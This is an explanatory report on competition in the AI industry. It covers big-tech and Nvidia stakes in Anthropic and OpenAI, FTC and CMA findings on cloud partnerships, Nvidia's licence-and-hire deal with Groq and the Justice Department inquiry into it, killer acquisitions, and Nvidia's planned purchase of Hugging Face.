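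The percentages given here for Nvidia's stake in Anthropic are estimates. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 and Microsoft committed $5 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at about $350 billion at the time, so $10 billion would have bought just under 3 percent of the company. Nvidia spent another $10 billion when Anthropic went public, which bought a little under 1 percent more.

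That second purchase was part of a $26 billion sale of shares to Anthropic's suppliers. Google also bought $10 billion worth, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought the rest, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shareholders therefore include suppliers of memory, manufacturing, chip design and cloud computing.

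Amazon could own much more, up to 23.6 percent, if it converted all of its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. It made its early investments through these notes, which convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share depending on the year, compared with a listing price of $83. A cap in the contract, which Amazon chose not to waive, stopped it from converting all of them. Google has less room to increase its holding because its contract limits it to 15 percent, according to Fortune.

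Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic have no votes but become ordinary voting shares when sold, Technopolis News reports. A company set up by Anthropic's founders was due to hold 50.1 percent of the votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Nvidia has also invested in many smaller developers, including Cohere and Reflection AI. It has reportedly held talks with Perplexity, an AI search company in which it already held shares. When SpaceX bought xAI with SpaceX shares in February 2026, Nvidia's stake in xAI presumably became a much smaller percentage of a much larger company.

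### A claim on profits without a say in decisions

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) distinguishes a shareholder's financial interest, meaning its claim on a company's profits, from its control over the company's decisions. The two often differ, as at Anthropic, where the founders have control with a minority of the shares, while Amazon and Google have large financial interests and no votes. Economists call holdings like Amazon's and Google's silent financial interests.

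A silent interest in a rival changes the owner's own behaviour. Normally, when Google loses a Gemini customer to Claude, it loses all the profit on that customer. As a shareholder in Anthropic, it gets a little of that profit back, so raising the price of Gemini costs it less. The size of this effect, as a fraction of the price, is:

pricing pressure = stake × share of lost customers who go to the rival × rival's margin

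Suppose Google raises the price of a $100 subscription and loses 1,000 customers. If 30 percent of them switch to Claude at the same price, and Anthropic keeps 60 percent of what they pay, Anthropic earns an extra 300 × $60 = $18,000. With a 14 percent stake in Anthropic, Google gains $2,520 of this, or $2.52 for each customer it lost. The pricing pressure is therefore 0.14 × 0.30 × 0.60, or about 2.5 percent of the price.

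This gives Google the same incentive to raise its price as a $2.52 increase in the cost of serving each customer. The price would usually rise by less than $2.52. For a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve, the simplest textbook case, it would rise by half that, or $1.26.

The stake in this example is based on evidence and rounded up from 13.4 percent. The 30 percent, the 60 percent and the equal prices are assumptions. If Google's lost customers instead went to other developers in proportion to the revenue estimated earlier, about 59 percent would go to Anthropic, and the pressure would nearly double.

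| Case | Stake | Lost customers who go to the rival | Rival's margin | Pricing pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic, as above | 14% | 30% | 60% | 2.5% |
| Google and Anthropic, customers spread by revenue | 13.4% | 59% | 60% | 4.7% |
| Google buys all of Anthropic | 100% | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Nvidia and Intel, AI chips (assumed figures) | 4% | 5% | 40% | 0.1% |

In 2010 Carl Shapiro, then chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said the division treated values of up to 5 percent as small when reviewing mergers. Google's stake falls below that level in both versions, though not by much in the second.

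Google also profits from Claude as a supplier. It keeps a fee when a customer buys Claude through its cloud marketplace. It also sells computing to Anthropic, which must pay the $121.3 billion in their contract "regardless of actual usage". An extra Claude customer therefore increases Google's computing revenue only if Anthropic needs more computing than it has already committed to buy, so the contract adds less to Google's incentive to support Claude than its size suggests.

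The calculation would change if Google could set Claude's price and used that power to drive customers away. Each customer Claude lost would cost Google 14 percent of $60, or $8.40. If 30 percent of those customers moved to Gemini and Google earned $60 on each, it would gain an average of $18 per lost customer, so it would be better off if Claude lost customers. A full owner would lose $60 to gain the same $18 and would want to keep them. This is why Salop and O'Brien find that partial ownership with full control can harm customers more than a complete merger.

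The formula covers only prices, while AI developers compete largely by releasing better models. A silent stake also weakens the incentive to release them. If a better version of Gemini took $500 million of profit from Anthropic, Google's share of that loss would be $67 million. That seems too little to deter Google from improving Gemini, since it can gain far more by leading the market. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes the stakes as hedges on the investors' own AI work. A hedge of this size reduces an investor's losses if it falls behind, but doesn't make falling behind attractive.

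### Nvidia's stake in Intel

Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of new Intel shares at $23.28 each. It completed the purchase that December, after US antitrust authorities cleared it. The exemption from antitrust notification for passive holdings of up to 10 percent generally does not apply to a buyer that competes with the company it invests in.

Intel sells few AI chips, so the shares give Nvidia almost no reason to charge more for its own. The two compete more directly in general-purpose server processors, which Intel has long dominated and Nvidia now also designs. If Intel gained half of the customers Nvidia lost there and earned a 40 percent margin, the pricing pressure would be 0.04 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.8 percent.

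The product agreement announced with the investment could have a larger effect. Intel will make server processors that connect directly to Nvidia's GPUs and PC chips that include Nvidia's graphics technology. If Intel earns money from Nvidia's AI systems, it has less reason to undercut them with its own AI chips. The agreement also puts pressure on AMD, which competes with Intel in processors and with Nvidia in GPUs.

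One benefit of Nvidia's $5 billion investment is that it helps Intel, which was short of money, remain one of the few potential competitors to TSMC in manufacturing advanced chips. However, Nvidia did not promise to use Intel's factories for its own chips.

### Suppliers that own parts of their customers

When a supplier owns part of a single customer and does not compete with it, the main concern is foreclosure.

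Hunold and Schluetter show that influence can matter as much as the direction of ownership. If a supplier can influence its customer's decisions, the customer will act partly in the supplier's interest, as if it owned shares in the supplier. If Amazon could influence Anthropic, Anthropic might choose Amazon's Trainium chips even when Google's TPUs were better value. Anthropic's large TPU orders suggest that this has not happened.

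Nvidia owns stakes in several customers that compete with each other, which could lead it to prefer that they compete less. Its interest in selling chips probably outweighs this. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic stopped undercutting each other and each earned an extra $1 billion a year. With about 3.5 percent of OpenAI and 3 percent of Anthropic, Nvidia's share would be $65 million a year. But higher prices would mean fewer users and less demand for computing. At a 75 percent margin, Nvidia would lose more than it gained if its annual chip sales fell by more than $87 million.

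That restraint disappears in a shortage, when other customers buy any chips that OpenAI and Anthropic don't need. Even then, Nvidia's small stakes give it no way to make the two developers compete less.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI are much larger than Nvidia's, and Amazon also owns part of OpenAI, as Microsoft does of Anthropic. Economists have debated for years whether investors that own parts of several competitors reduce competition among them. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, considers it unsettled how ownership translates into control, and argues that much of the evidence is only weakly connected to economic theory. The debate has mainly been about fund managers that hold voting shares, so it offers even less support for the claim that non-voting shares lead to high prices. So far there is little sign that OpenAI and Anthropic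 are competing less hard, since the prices businesses pay have been falling.

A common supplier can also unintentionally pass information between competitors. A cloud company that serves both leaders may know how much computing each has ordered and when it will arrive, and can use this to estimate roughly when each will train its next model. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic states in its prospectus that its cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms on the platforms they run. Sales through those platforms provided about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

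### What the FTC found in the contracts

The most detailed public evidence on how such partnerships work comes from a study the FTC published in January 2025. In January 2024, the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to answer questions and hand over documents under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it do so without accusing companies of anything.

The orders covered the partnership agreements (including side letters), the reasons for each deal, each investor's influence over its partner, executives' analyses of the effect on competition, and any expectation of exclusivity or privileged access. The companies supplied material until September 2024.

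At that time Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and it reportedly added $750 million the next month. Amazon's investment in Anthropic reached $8 billion in November 2024, and Google's was about $2.55 billion.

The developers' spending commitments were similar in size to the investments. In September 2023, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount that Amazon then planned to invest. Internal documents suggested that more than one investor saw the investments and the cloud spending as linked, although one investor had said publicly that a separate team negotiated its cloud contract. One cloud company listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another wrote that it could resell the equipment or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

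By 2026, Anthropic's purchase commitments to Amazon and Google had grown larger than their investments in it. Amazon had invested about $18 billion, enough to cover 16 percent of Anthropic's $110 billion commitment. Google's $33 billion would cover 27 percent of Anthropic's commitment to Google. Most of the money for these purchases must therefore come from customers or other investors, so the term "circular financing" describes these deals less well than it did in 2023.

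The restrictions on developers varied. OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, which tied up Microsoft's capacity too. Another kind of clause required a developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, and barred it from releasing new models to its own customers first. Several contracts also limited how far a developer could extend the partnership's benefits to other cloud companies.

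The most troubling findings for competition concern investors' access to their partners' information. At least one cloud company could see its partner's sales and customer numbers, and one received weekly revenue trends. One had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Engineers from one partner could spend most of their time at the other. A cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive, and one of the five companies wrote about the risk of investors "cloning" their partners' research.

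In return, developers received benefits that included engineering help, access to business customers and discounts larger than some of those the cloud companies advertised. One participant estimated that working together had also improved the performance of the cloud companies' chips for their price. At least one cloud company wanted to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips. Such partnerships may therefore have helped Trainium and the TPU become alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

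These findings are hard to apply to a particular company. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote "at least one" partner without naming it, so a practice may have occurred in only one of the three partnerships. The staff also collected no evidence from rival developers or smaller cloud companies, and said they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis. In the partial dissent that Holyoak joined, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the facts. He became chairman of the FTC three days later.

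Lina Khan, the previous FTC chair, ordered the study. She said in an FTC press release when it came out that such partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. At the time of Anthropic's listing, she told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

### The British decisions

Britain's CMA examined the same three partnerships and concluded, for differing reasons, that it could not review any of them as a merger. It did not find that any of them was good for competition.

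The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that the partnership did not meet the size tests for a merger investigation. Anthropic's UK revenue was below the £70 million threshold, and the two companies together did not supply a quarter of any product or service in Britain. The CMA therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that British merger law covers. It noted, however, that Amazon had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues.

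Two months later, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) went further and found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seats. It had consultation rights like Amazon's, but so did other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's. The CMA also read the companies' internal documents and found frequent contact, mostly about technical matters, but no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google.

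The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) reached the opposite finding on influence. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. But the CMA normally has only four months after a deal closes or becomes public to open a full investigation, so it was years too late to investigate that change of control. It could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control, the power to determine OpenAI's policy.

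Events in November 2023 suggested that Microsoft might have gained influence over OpenAI. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without telling Microsoft beforehand. Two days later Microsoft said it had hired Altman, and it then offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to join him. Altman returned to OpenAI within five days of his dismissal, and most of the board left.

OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft did not have material influence over it. It later described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using them as leverage, but the published decision omits the details. In January 2025, during the CMA's investigation, Microsoft loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. It kept a right of first refusal on new capacity but allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity with others, mainly for research and training.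 The CMA gave particular weight to these changes when it concluded in March that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control.

In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google invested tens of billions of dollars more in Anthropic. Fortune reports that in April 2026 alone Google promised up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depended on milestones.

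Anthropic is also no longer too small for the CMA to review its deals. Britain raised its revenue threshold for merger review to £100 million in 2025, but if only 1 percent of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate came from Britain, its UK revenue would be about £600 million. The CMA could therefore review a future deal that gave Amazon or Google more influence over Anthropic. Buying more non-voting shares might not give them enough influence to qualify, but a supply contract might, since the CMA considers that dependence on one supplier of computing can create material influence even without any shares.

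### Whether several investors are better than one

The best defence of these investments in Anthropic is that the investors compete with each other. The CMA found that Anthropic had arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. It bought computing power from Amazon and Google, sold its models through several channels and kept raising money from other investors. If Amazon raised its prices or demanded exclusivity, Anthropic could place its next order with Google, Microsoft or another supplier.

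OpenAI's history supports this argument. While Microsoft was its largest investor and only cloud provider, OpenAI could not add capacity elsewhere without Microsoft's consent. OpenAI was also slow to move its software to Microsoft's cloud. FTC staff found signs that the transfer was still under way 17 months after the partnership began. OpenAI has since taken money and chips from several competing suppliers.

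Having several suppliers protects Anthropic less when it has already ordered the computing. It must pay Amazon until 2036 and Google until 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity, so it can move only its additional orders. Having several suppliers also doesn't solve conflicts that they all share. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors, and warns that they may give priority to their own needs or to "competitors in which they have invested". All three would also benefit if more of Anthropic's customers bought Claude through a cloud marketplace instead of directly.

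Interest groups that wrote to the CMA in 2024 disagreed about what would have happened without these deals. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, pointed out that the CMA had counted over 300 competitors developing AI models. It also said it had seen no credible reports that Anthropic would otherwise have competed with Amazon in cloud computing. ARTICLE 19 (2024) and other civil society groups argued that large technology companies were using such deals to control start-ups before the start-ups could threaten them, and had structured the deals to avoid scrutiny.

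Anthropic's growth since then fits neither account well. It has become a serious competitor to Google's Gemini, which the civil society groups did not expect of a company closely tied to Google. But the number of developers is a poor measure of competition when two of them earn most of the revenue.

Having several investors protects a developer more than it protects the developer's rivals. Amazon, Google and Nvidia all want to supply Anthropic because it buys so much, but a small developer cannot expect them to compete for its orders in the same way. In 2023, one of the cloud companies in the FTC's study wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods and could not commit to long contracts.

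## Nvidia's licence from Groq and the hiring of its leaders

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the designs of Groq, a start-up whose chips could run AI models faster than Nvidia's, and hired its founder and many of its engineers. The press put the price at $20 billion, while Nvidia recorded about $17 billion in its accounts. Groq still exists as a separate company, but it has lost most of the people who made it a threat to Nvidia. The US Justice Department is investigating whether the two companies structured the deal as a licence and hirings to avoid merger review, although any fine would be very small compared with the price.

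### How Groq's chips differed

Groq designed its chips, called language processing units or LPUs, only for inference. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, had earlier helped start Google's TPU project.

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the hardware must read the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 21 milliseconds and a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second. A GPU can serve many users with each pass, which lowers the cost of each answer but doesn't make it arrive sooner.

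Groq put the memory on the processor itself. Its first chip could read that memory at up to 80 terabytes a second, about 24 times the H100's rate. In early 2024 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 241 tokens a second from Groq's service running a Llama model with 70 billion weights. But each of these first chips held only 230 megabytes, so a 70-gigabyte model had to be split across more than 300 of them. Groq's software kept the chips synchronized by scheduling every movement of data in advance, so the engineers who wrote it mattered as much as the chip design.

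Groq's first chips also needed no high-bandwidth memory and no advanced packaging, so Nvidia's large reservations of memory could not hold the company back.

Groq competed for only part of Nvidia's business. Its chips were not meant for training, and a system of several hundred of them makes sense only for customers with a lot of traffic or a strong need for speed. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two US senators who wrote to Nvidia about the deal, cite a Groq investor's statement that customers found the chips faster and cheaper than anything from Nvidia, and Groq's own claim of up to ten times the energy efficiency of GPUs. Because the investor and Groq both stood to gain from promoting the chips, OpenAI's reported interest in using them for some inference work is better evidence that Groq was a real alternative.

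### What Nvidia paid for

Groq announced that Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other employees would join Nvidia, and that Simon Edwards would take over as chief executive. GroqCloud, which sells access to models running on Groq's chips, would continue. Nvidia planned from the start to build Groq's chip design into its own products, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025). Axios reported that about 90 percent of Groq's employees were expected to move to Nvidia.

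Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion, due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), which cites the company's annual filing. By 26 July 2026 Nvidia had paid $2.9 billion of the remainder and still owed $986 million. The press figure may be higher because it includes shares that the engineers earn only if they stay, which accountants treat as wages.

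The filing values Groq's technology at $2.5 billion and records another $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. Nvidia therefore paid about 85 percent of the money for something other than the technology, presumably the engineers and the profits it expects from combining their work with its own. Nvidia had $5.2 billion of goodwill on its books in January 2025, before the deal (Nvidia, 2026).

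US accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it acquires a business, not when it just buys assets. Yet Nvidia said in March 2026 that it "did not acquire Groq", according to Catenaa's *Nvidia 20bn deal with Groq to be probed by Senate*. That statement does not strictly conflict with Nvidia's accounts, because accounting and antitrust law define an acquisition differently. But the accounts make it harder to describe the deal as a licence followed by ordinary hiring.

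### What Nvidia has done with the technology

Less than three months after the deal, Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, an inference processor that uses Groq's technology and works with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia lists the LPU as one of seven chips that "work together as one system" in Vera Rubin. Its sales figures for Vera Rubin don't show how many customers bought LPUs.

Warren and Blumenthal write, citing Reuters, that OpenAI's talks with Groq ended after the deal. OpenAI later ordered inference capacity from Nvidia, but it did not depend on Nvidia alone for speed. Within weeks of the Groq deal, it signed its contract with Cerebras, which, like Groq, keeps a model's weights in memory on the processor. Customers still have a choice of fast inference hardware, but from fewer independent vendors.

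Groq can still sell computing from its existing chips and license its designs to others, but developing the next generation will be much harder without most of its engineers. Another chip company that took a licence would have the same problem, because it would get the designs and software without many of the people who understand them. The senators therefore expect future improvements to come from inside Nvidia. They asked Nvidia whether other firms could still license the LPU and who would own the rights to it.

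### Why the deal may have needed no filing

The Groq deal's price was more than 130 times the HSR Act's basic threshold for notifying the antitrust agencies, which was $126.4 million in December 2025. If Nvidia had bought Groq outright, both companies would have had to file documents about competition and wait before closing the deal. The agencies could then have demanded more material, which often extends a review to most of a year.

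The licence and the hiring generally fall outside the Act, because Groq still owns its technology and its employees are not assets it can sell. Under this reading, Nvidia could pay $17 billion without notifying anyone, even though a company would normally have to file to buy $150 million of a competitor's factories.

An FTC regulation lets the agencies ignore the form of a deal and apply the law to its substance if the companies used a "device" for the purpose of avoiding notification. The agencies must therefore show that the companies meant to avoid a filing and that the deal was in substance a purchase that required one.

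The US government used this rule against Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business in 2016. Toshiba sold the voting shares to a new company for a nominal sum, while Canon paid $6.1 billion for an option on them. This let Toshiba book the money before the antitrust reviews ended. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million, and Canon kept the business. A case against Nvidia would be harder for the government, because Canon had an option on the business and ended up owning all of it, while Nvidia has no such right over Groq.

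### The Justice Department's inquiry

The Justice Department opened its inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal, but it became public only when The New York Times reported it on 9 September 2026. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) summarises that report, which cites two people familiar with the matter. The department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and it has sent the company a formal request for information. It could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. No further step had become public by early December.

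Nvidia replied that Groq's story was "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that this defends the deal's result but does not address why the companies chose its structure. Stanciuc also expects the case to be difficult, because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company.

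Evidence of the deal's purpose will probably be in the companies' emails and early drafts. If Nvidia first discussed buying Groq and changed the plan after its lawyers warned of a long review, the department would have a good case on that point. Nvidia might answer that it wanted the engineers at work quickly and had no use for GroqCloud, which competes with Nvidia's cloud customers.

A fine would have little financial effect on Nvidia. The maximum penalty for failing to file was $53,088 a day in 2025. At that rate, the maximum fine for a violation that began on 24 December 2025 would have reached about $18 million by 5 December 2026, or 0.1 percent of the deal's price. Nvidia earned that much operating profit about every half hour in the October 2026 quarter. A ruling that the deal required a filing would matter more, because it would make the same structure riskier for other companies to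 use.

The department could also challenge the deal itself, with or without a filing violation, but market shares would do little to support its case. Groq reportedly aimed for $500 million of revenue in 2025, against Nvidia's $193.7 billion from data centres in the fiscal year to January 2026. If Nvidia had 92 percent of the market, Groq had about 0.24 percent, and combining them would add only 44 points to the HHI, less than half the increase the merger guidelines require for a presumption of harm. The government would have to base its case on the competitor Groq might have become. The 2001 *Microsoft* ruling would help, because the court did not require proof that the young technologies Microsoft had excluded would have succeeded, only that they were reasonable threats to its monopoly.

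Even if the government won, it would struggle to restore competition, because a court can't order engineers to return to their former employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory. A court could perhaps require Nvidia to release the engineers from any promise not to compete, or to share its improvements to the LPU with other licensees. Pre-merger notification exists largely to avoid this problem, by letting the agencies act before the companies combine.

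### Earlier deals of the same form

Licence-and-hire deals spread through the AI industry in 2024. The prices below are mostly press reports.

| Deal | Date | Price | Start-up's product | Known reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Chatbot | Cleared in Britain; FTC inquiry reported |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | Software agents | Informal FTC questions reported |
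| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Chatbots that play characters | Justice Department inquiry reported |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Coding tool | None known |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica | September 2025 | Over $900 million | Hardware for connecting AI chips | None known |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | About $17 billion | Inference chips | Justice Department inquiry reported |

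The start-ups fared differently afterwards. Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal recount in a letter to the two US agencies that Windsurf lost its chief executive but kept its product and most of its staff, and that another start-up, Cognition AI, bought what remained of the company that month. Much of Windsurf therefore went to a smaller competitor of Google, which would not have happened if Google had bought the whole company.

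European authorities have been more willing than American ones to treat these deals as mergers. In the Inflection case, the CMA decided that a team and its know-how, together with a licence, could count as a business under British merger law. It cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor with few British users. Germany's competition authority and the European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but neither could review it. Inflection did too little business in Germany, and the deal did not meet the EU's size thresholds.

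Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could probably have reviewed the Groq deal. Since January 2025 it has been able to examine a merger if one company has at least a third of a British market and more than £350 million of revenue in Britain, and the other has some connection to Britain. Nvidia almost certainly meets the first condition. But the CMA's four-month limit passed in April 2026, and it had not announced an investigation.

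### Killer acquisitions

In a killer acquisition, an established company buys a potential competitor to shut down its project. Suppose a drug company earns $100 million from an existing drug. A start-up can spend $30 million to develop a competing drug that would earn $50 million and reduce the older drug's profit to $40 million. On its own, the start-up would develop the drug and gain $20 million. If one company owned both drugs, they would earn $120 million together, so the new drug would add only $20 million, less than its $30 million cost. The established company would pay up to $60 million to stop the project, and the start-up would accept anything above $20 million, so both would gain from a sale that leaves patients without the new drug.

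Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma tested this theory in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), using data on more than 16,000 drug projects. They counted an acquired project as overlapping if it was for the same type of treatment and worked through the same biological mechanism as one of the buyer's own drugs. Buyers continued 13.4 percent of the overlapping projects and 17.5 percent of the others, so overlapping projects were about 23 percent less likely to be continued.

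The economists then estimated how many acquisitions were killers. If a fraction k of overlapping purchases always ended the project, and the rest continued at the normal rate, then

(1 − k) × 17.5 = 13.4

which makes k about 23 percent. Slightly less than a quarter of all acquisitions overlapped, so at least 5.3 percent of the total were killer acquisitions. Their upper estimate was 7.4 percent.

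Buyers might also drop overlapping projects for innocent reasons, such as avoiding duplicate research. But the effect was strongest when the buyer faced little competition and its own patent had many years left, which is when a new rival would have cost it the most. Killer acquisitions clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify the US agencies. This suggests that companies arrange deals to avoid review, though the drug companies did so through smaller purchases, not licences.

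### Whether Groq fits

Nvidia released a product based on Groq's technology within three months, and its sales network can put the LPU in far more data centres than Groq could have reached alone. Shelving the technology would have made little sense in 2026, when customers were buying every chip Nvidia could make.

The deal may still have reduced competition, because Nvidia has a reason to charge more for the LPU than Groq would, since LPU sales can replace sales of its GPUs. Suppose a set of LPUs can do the work of one GPU that sells for $40,000, and the set and the GPU each cost $10,000 to make. An independent Groq would profit at any price above $10,000 and might charge $25,000 to win customers. Nvidia would lose $30,000 of profit on the GPU whenever a customer bought the LPUs instead, so it would want at least $40,000 for them. Nvidia wouldn't have this reason to charge more if the LPU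 did work that GPUs can't, or if customers bought it in addition to their GPUs. Nvidia's decision to sell the LPU as part of Vera Rubin suggests that customers will buy both. It also gives customers who want the LPU a reason to buy the rest of Nvidia's system.

Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion in September 2025, according to Webull, and Nvidia paid about $10 billion more than that three months later. Preventing competition could justify such a premium. At the October 2026 rate, 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue is $4.3 billion a year, so if an independent Groq would have forced Nvidia to cut its prices by just 1 percent, the premium would pay for itself in less than two and a half years. But Nvidia could also afford to pay more because it can sell the technology to many more customers, so the price alone doesn't show which reason explains the premium.

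A merger of this kind can also harm innovation. If Nvidia would otherwise have developed its own low-latency chip, customers would have had two competing designs instead of one. Economists sometimes call this a reverse killer acquisition, because the buyer drops its own project. Warren and Blumenthal do not make this argument, but it fits a company with Nvidia's research budget at least as well as their fear that Groq's technology will stagnate.

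### The case for licence-and-hire deals

A ban on selling chip start-ups to Nvidia could discourage investment in them and so reduce the number of future competitors. These start-ups need hundreds of millions of dollars before they sell anything, and most fail. Suppose a fund invests $100 million in each of ten, and nine fail. If Nvidia would pay the fund $1.2 billion for its share of the tenth, the fund earns $200 million. If the law prevents that sale and the next-best buyer offers $800 million, the fund loses $200 million. A fund that expected this loss would not have invested in any of the ten.

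A slow review can also ruin the company it is meant to protect. Amazon abandoned its purchase of the robot vacuum maker iRobot in January 2024 after the European Commission objected. iRobot immediately cut almost a third of its staff, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. In AI, where a model or chip can become outdated within a year, employees may leave long before an agency decides.

These arguments apply less well to Groq than to a start-up in trouble. Groq had raised $750 million three months before the deal, so it could have kept competing while its investors waited for another buyer or a share listing, though they might have earned less that way. The example of the fund also assumes that Nvidia offers more because it can make better use of the technology. If Nvidia offers more to protect its prices, its customers ultimately pay for the investors' return.

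The prospect of such a sale can also change what start-ups build. In *Entry for Buyout* (1988), the economist Eric Rasmusen showed that a company may enter a market mainly so that the established firm will buy it. The prospect of a buyout encourages entry but does little for competition if every successful entrant sells to the same firm. A founder who expects to sell to Nvidia has more reason to design a chip that works well alongside Nvidia's GPUs than one that replaces them.

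## Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face and its earlier mergers

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open AI models, for about $12.9 billion. Hugging Face earns so little that Nvidia could lose all of the site's revenue and still break even by selling about 5,000 more chips a year. But developers can copy the models and most of the software to another site, so it is a more realistic worry that Nvidia would give its own chips small, hard-to-notice advantages than that it would try to shut rivals out. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open, but by early December 2026 no authority had made that promise binding, and the deal still needed clearance.

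### What Hugging Face does

Developers upload their open-weight models to Hugging Face, each with a page explaining how to use it. Other people download the models, adapt them and often upload the results. Nvidia said in its announcement of the deal that Hugging Face has a community of more than 18 million people and hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets.

Hugging Face hosts so many models that people rely on its search and its rankings by downloads, likes and recent popularity. A high ranking can bring attention to a developer with no sales force abroad. Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, became the site's most-liked model in September 2026, EconoTimes reports.

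Hugging Face also writes free software. Its main library, Transformers, lets programmers load thousands of different models with the same few commands. Companion packages adapt models to chips from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, which saves these Nvidia rivals a lot of work. If adapting one model to a new chip takes an engineer a week, adapting a thousand takes about 20 years, whereas adapting the library once covers most of them.

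The third service is routing. A developer sends Hugging Face a request that names a model, and Hugging Face passes it to one of several companies that run the model. Some of them, including the start-ups Cerebras and SambaNova, use chips they designed themselves. The developer can choose a company or let the service choose. Routing can help a small chip maker win customers whose own software is written for Nvidia's CUDA, because those customers never have to program its chip.

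Large buyers of rival chips need Hugging Face much less than smaller developers do. Anthropic, for example, uses its own engineers to run its models on Google's TPUs and doesn't need a public catalogue. A platform biased toward Nvidia could do the most harm to smaller developers and the newer chip makers that want to reach them.

### The price and the promises

The companies signed the agreement on 2 September. Hugging Face's shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion, and employees who stay would receive up to about $1 billion in stock, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026), which cites Nvidia's filing. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

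Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million, according to a report by The Information cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026). Fortune (2026) gives the same figure and adds that the company has described itself as nearing profitability. At $12.9 billion, Nvidia is paying about 86 times revenue for a business that makes little or no profit.

In late 2025 Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that valued it at $7 billion, reportedly because it did not want one dominant investor. Less than a year later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Nvidia's Jensen Huang about a sale, according to Huang. The shareholders will get about 70 percent more than the earlier valuation. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the software company Salesforce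 also wanted to buy Hugging Face, which may explain part of the increase.

Salesforce's interest also matters to a competition authority, because an owner that sells no AI chips could have supplied money without the same conflict of interest. That would weaken a common argument for mergers, that the company being bought needs a richer owner.

AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in Hugging Face in 2023, alongside Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so they will share in the proceeds of the sale. These payments are weak evidence of whether the deal harms them, because a small shareholder usually can't stop a sale and is paid even if it objects to the buyer.

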